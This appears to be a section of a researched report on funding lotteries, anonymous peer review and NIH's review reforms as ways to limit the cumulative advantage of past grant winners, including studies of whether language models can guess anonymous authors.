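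The European Union gives employers more room to favour the under-represented sex. They may prefer a woman who is as well qualified as a man if they also consider each candidate's individual circumstances. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that allowed universities to appoint less qualified candidates to professorships because of their sex. The same year, it accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. A 2022 directive sets large listed companies a target of filling 40 percent of non-executive board seats, or 33 percent of all board seats, with members of the under-represented sex by June 2026. It too gives candidates of that sex priority only when they are equally qualified.

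A cap per person largely avoids these limits because it treats people with the same record alike. A place reserved for people an institution has never appointed also largely avoids them, as long as it is open to newcomers of any race, sex or age.

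## Do lotteries and anonymous review weaken the advantage of past winners?

Hiding authors' names weakens the advantage of well-known researchers, judging by two experiments with human reviewers. Lotteries probably weaken it too, but only among applicants who first pass a quality test. The four funders with the best-known lotteries have reported on women, ethnic minorities and early-career researchers, but not on how often past winners win again.

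### From the threshold to the draw

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, or too close in quality to rank, and a random draw picks the winners among them. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. According to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), three panel members read each anonymous proposal and vote on whether the idea is workable and could transform its field. Each proposal with at least two yes votes gets a random number from a spreadsheet. The council then funds proposals in order, starting with the lowest number, until the money runs out.

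The draw removes any preference the panel might have had among these proposals. In the model of Anna and Ben, it sets γ to 0. But an applicant must succeed twice:

chance of a grant = chance of passing the threshold × chance of winning the draw

In a hypothetical example, 100 past winners and 100 newcomers apply for 60 grants. A panel that ranks every applicant gives 50 grants to past winners and 10 to newcomers. If the panel only sets a threshold and a lottery chooses among those who pass, 80 past winners and 40 newcomers enter the draw. About half of each group is funded, which gives about 40 grants to past winners and 20 to newcomers. The past winners' lead falls from 5:1 to 2:1. The draw can't reduce it further because past winners were twice as likely to pass the threshold. Some or all of the remaining lead may reflect better proposals.

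In New Zealand, the panels rejected 308 of the 394 applications made from 2013 to 2019. Of the 86 that entered the lottery, 56 won. Even with the lottery, the panels made about nine in ten of the rejections.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) leaves even less to chance, since it funds the best proposals directly and can use a draw for those near the funding line. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a 2019 round of postdoctoral fellowships, only 8 of 134 applications entered the draw, which decided four of the 72 awards.

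Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a way to decide which proposals are too close to separate. Their statistical model corrects for strict and generous panel members, then calculates

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the chance that each is at least as good

Suppose a proposal has ten rivals. Three are certainly better, five are certainly worse, and two have an even chance of being better. Its expected rank is 1 + 3 + (2 × 0.5), or 5. The model also gives a range of plausible ranks, and the proposal can enter the lottery if that range crosses the funding line.

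The width of the range therefore determines how much the draw matters. Heyard and colleagues used a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the true rank, which they call "a political choice" to keep the draws small. When they applied it to fellowship proposals from 2020, only 8 of the 79 that panels had discussed would have entered a draw. A 95 percent range would have put more proposals in the draw. A larger draw might be justified, since Bieri and colleagues cite research in which two independent panels made the same decision on 65 to 83 percent of applications.

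Under the Swiss National Science Foundation's current *Evaluation procedure*, the lottery is optional, and reviewers rate applicants' track records before any draw. Past winners therefore probably keep most of whatever advantage their records give them.

### Who applied and who won

None of these funders randomly chose which competitions would use a lottery. The evidence on who benefits comes mainly from comparing the years before and after a funder introduced one, and other things may also have changed over that time.

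The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, introduced a draw in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. The first two rows of the table come from the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), and the third comes from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

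| Applicants | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13%, 19% | 11%, 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3%, 4% | 2%, 3% |
| All non-white | 25%, 35% | 19%, 34% |

In the first two rows, awards rose by the same number of percentage points as applications, so the lottery may have helped mainly by increasing the number of applicants. In the third row, the gap between applications and awards shrank from six points to one, so selection may also have become more even. The Academy's threshold matters less than New Zealand's, since about 60 percent of applicants pass it.

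Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, provide stronger evidence on who applied. They compared the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowships, which helps to rule out explanations that would affect all its schemes. About 500 more people a year applied for the small grants, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The draw attracted more applicants from the established, large research universities of the Russell Group as well as from other institutions.

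The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports that some universities won one of these grants for the first time. Yet the share of awards going to independent researchers and those outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85 to 87 percent. And a university's first grant may go to a professor who has won many grants elsewhere.

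In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, added a lottery to a programme for risky research ideas. Knoke explains in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round without knowing who had written them. The foundation then put all the fundable proposals, including the jury's choices, into a drum and drew the same number again. Women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four, which matched their share of applications.

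More early-career researchers also won, although the mix of applicants stayed much the same, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), which summarises a talk by the foundation's Ulrike Bischler. This result is the most relevant to cumulative advantage, since people early in their careers have had less time to win grants. It also suggests that anonymous review had not put them on equal terms with senior researchers. The jury may have preferred senior researchers' proposals even without seeing their names, perhaps because experience helps people write a convincing proposal.

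Bischler says the draw did not lower quality, because 60 percent of both the jury-selected and the drawn projects led to publications. This result is reassuring but imprecise. If each group had 60 projects, for example, chance could easily produce equal rates even if the true rates differed by 15 percentage points. The jury's favourites were also entered in the draw, which may have made the groups more alike.

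A lottery can also come before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching. In 2024 the foundation received 5,792 eligible outlines of up to 1,500 characters and randomly selected 500 applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 winners. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this process cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to had written a full proposal.

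Moving the draw does not by itself help newcomers, because an applicant's chance of an award is the product of the chances at the two steps, whatever their order. But a short outline may attract people who can't spare weeks for a full proposal. Women's share of applications rose from 41 percent in the earlier round to 45 percent, and their share of awards rose from 38 to 47 percent, though the rise in awards could be due to chance. The earlier round was also first come, first served, which may have favoured people with time to apply quickly, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary peer review.

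Taking discretion away from reviewers can also hurt an under-represented group. Under the official procedure in the Swiss fellowship round, panels discussed the applications that were neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, and 29 of the 48 women who applied won funding. A simulated procedure that used only the two reviewers' scores, with a draw for ties, would have funded 25. Bieri and colleagues suggest that panels may have taken gender into account. A panel that wanted to help newcomers could likewise take into account whether an applicant is new.

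### How applicants and universities reacted

Liu and colleagues found that 63 percent of the New Zealand applicants who answered their survey accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not. Only 40 percent wanted it for other kinds of grant. Among those who knew their results, 78 percent of winners approved, compared with 44 percent of people the panel had rejected. Only 39 percent of those invited replied, and winners were much more likely to reply, so support among all applicants was probably lower.

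The Swiss foundation received no reactions. In the German scheme where the draw came first, applicants split almost evenly between that system and conventional review.

Universities don't seem to value a grant less because it was awarded by lottery. Gerhard Fischerauer, a professor who won one from the Volkswagen Foundation, said he had never heard colleagues dismiss such a grant as luck. Dagmar Simon, who helped to evaluate the programme, attributes this to the foundation's high reputation. If later funders take the same view, the grant will help winners in their next competition as much as any other grant would. The lottery spreads first successes more widely, but those who win would still have an advantage later.

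Losing a draw may also discourage applicants less than losing to a ranking. The British Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that unsuccessful applicants could tell their universities they had passed the quality test. New Zealand tells such applicants that their proposal was "fundable but not funded". Knowing this might encourage them to reapply, which matters because the large study of 14 grant programmes found that past winners' advantage came mainly from reapplying more often. But nobody has reported whether people who lose a draw reapply more than people who lose to a ranking.

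### What a draw can measure

Everyone in a lottery has passed the same threshold and only chance separates winners from losers, so any systematic difference in their later careers must come from winning. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, pointed out that lotteries could therefore be used to learn how funding affects researchers. Studies that compare applicants just above and just below a funding line, by contrast, have to assume that the two groups are equally good.

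The alternative is to adjust for differences that appear in the data. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* did this for British medical researchers and found that an award raised later research income but had no detectable effect on publications or citations. That agrees with the Dutch study of early-career grants, but winners may also have differed in ways the data did not capture, a doubt that choosing them by lottery would remove.

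The Volkswagen Foundation's comparison of projects chosen by a jury with projects chosen by lottery does not answer this question, because both groups received money. Answering it would also require tracking the fundable proposals that neither the jury nor the lottery picked.

New Zealand's 56 winners and 30 losers are too few to detect a modest gap in later success. If about 20 percent of losers went on to win another grant, the winners' rate would have to be more than 25 points higher for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. At the British Academy, six rounds of about 1,000 applications would put roughly 3,600 into the draw. If a third of them won, the Academy could detect a gap of about four points. It might still miss an effect of two or three points, which is what the study of 14 programmes found, and a £10,000 grant may do less for a career than a larger one.

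The Academy should also count grants from other funders. Track records don't affect its own draw, so any favouritism towards past winners would appear mainly where reviewers still rank applicants.

To test the lottery itself, a funder would have to randomly assign proposals to a draw or to the usual panel. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches such a trial for a British health programme. The trial would measure the benefit to patients, but a funder could also record how many winners had won funding before.

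### Hiding names from human reviewers

In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe a randomised experiment on anonymity at WSDM, a computer science conference with 500 submissions. Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not.

Reviewers who saw the names were more likely than reviewers who did not to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at top universities or companies. The odds of a favourable recommendation were about 1.6 times as high for famous authors, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 62 percent. The famous authors were past winners, with at least three earlier papers at the same conference.

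In *Nobel and novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate, and varied which author's name appeared. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only the associate's. Anonymity therefore removed a 25-percentage-point advantage for the laureate and a 17-point penalty for the associate.

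The experiment resembles Merton's story about Lord Rayleigh, but with a control group. It tested only one paper, with an extreme difference in fame, so most authors would gain or lose less. The effect is large compared with the small shifts that famous names caused in many AI judges' scores, but the tests are too different to show that people are more biased than the models.

When applications are anonymous, a famous name can't impress the panel, but a long record still can. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2024 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2023) forbid applicants to name the investigators or their institution in the body of the application, but encourage them to describe their skills, experience and research environment.

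### A framework that keeps the names

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has tried to reduce the influence of reputation without hiding names. Reviewers used to give separate scores for the investigators and their institution. For most research project grant applications due since 25 January 2025, they score only the importance of the research and its rigour and feasibility. They then judge whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient, but do not score them. NIH's *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (2025) lists reputational bias as one of the problems the change addresses.

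This stops a star from earning more points than a competent applicant in that category. But reviewers still know who is applying and still give an overall score. A reviewer impressed by a famous laboratory could rate its plan as more feasible.

Little follow-up has been published. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) presents four video excerpts of panel chairs describing their impressions, which can't show whether less established applicants now do better. Success rates before and after the framework took effect would also be hard to compare, because panels began discussing fewer applications after a lapse in federal funding in 2025. The share discussed fell from about half to between 30 and 35 percent, according to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*.

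NIH may soon change the system again. *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) describes a plan to sort applications into three broad categories. Broad categories avoid false precision, but they give officials more room to choose among the applications within each one. Officials could make those choices by lottery, but NIH wants its institutes to consider all the information from peer review.

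### Can AI work out who wrote a paper?

Language models can sometimes guess an author from the text alone, though less reliably than the headline figures suggest. Gloire and Mitra (*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, 2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training data ended, and had them choose from five candidates, one of whom was a real author. The openly available Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right person first 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

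Twenty graduate researchers scored 11 percent on the same kind of task. Although they made only 100 guesses, their score is clearly worse than chance, which suggests that something about the test misled them. Comparing the model with random guessing is therefore more informative than saying it did nearly four times as well as people.

The result also depends on who the other four candidates are. Gloire and Mitra had the model list candidates until their combined probability reached 50 percent. When these decoys came from unrelated fields, the list averaged 1.8 names and included the author 84 percent of the time. When the decoys came from the OpenAlex database and had very similar interests to the author, the list averaged 2.8 names and included the author 51 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a random list of that length. The model was apparently recognising research topics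 more than the author's way of thinking, and human experts can recognise topics too.

Longer texts make their writers easier to identify. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on papers' text and the names in their bibliographies. It correctly attributed up to 73 percent of papers in collections with up to 2,000 authors. Such a system needs earlier papers by the same person, so it can't identify someone who has never published.

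Anonymity may fail mainly for established authors. A reviewer who recognises one can still favour her, while a beginner stays anonymous. Gloire and Mitra found little difference between authors with many and few publications when the model saw only abstracts, so the imbalance may be small in that case. It is probably larger when a model has memorised a well-known paper or can find a preprint, the situation in which prestigious authors had an edge in borderline conference decisions.

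Imperfect anonymity can still help. Reviewers in the WSDM experiment could also have guessed some names, yet hiding them made a difference. A name on the first page influences everyone who reads it, while a hidden name can influence only reviewers who act on a guess or look it up.

### When people need to know the name

Parties to an arbitration must know who their arbitrator is, if only to check for conflicts of interest. They also choose arbitrators partly for their personal qualities and past conduct, which an anonymous profile would conceal. A lawyer who is free to pick a trusted arbitrator is unlikely to accept one chosen by lottery.

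An institution could use a draw for the appointments it makes itself. Italy and Spain have used draws to choose the evaluators of future professors. According to DORA, Basel University in the eighteenth century filled professorships by drawing from a list of three qualified candidates.

The same method would suit an AI recommender. If a tool found ten suitable arbitrators and the institution drew one at random, the order of the ten would no longer matter. The institution could remove anyone who has a conflict of interest or is unavailable before the draw. Journals could choose one of their reviewers in the same way, with less risk.

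The shortlist would then determine who could be drawn, as the threshold does. If the tool filled it with the ten people who had sat most often, the draw would spread appointments among them and exclude everyone seeking a first case.
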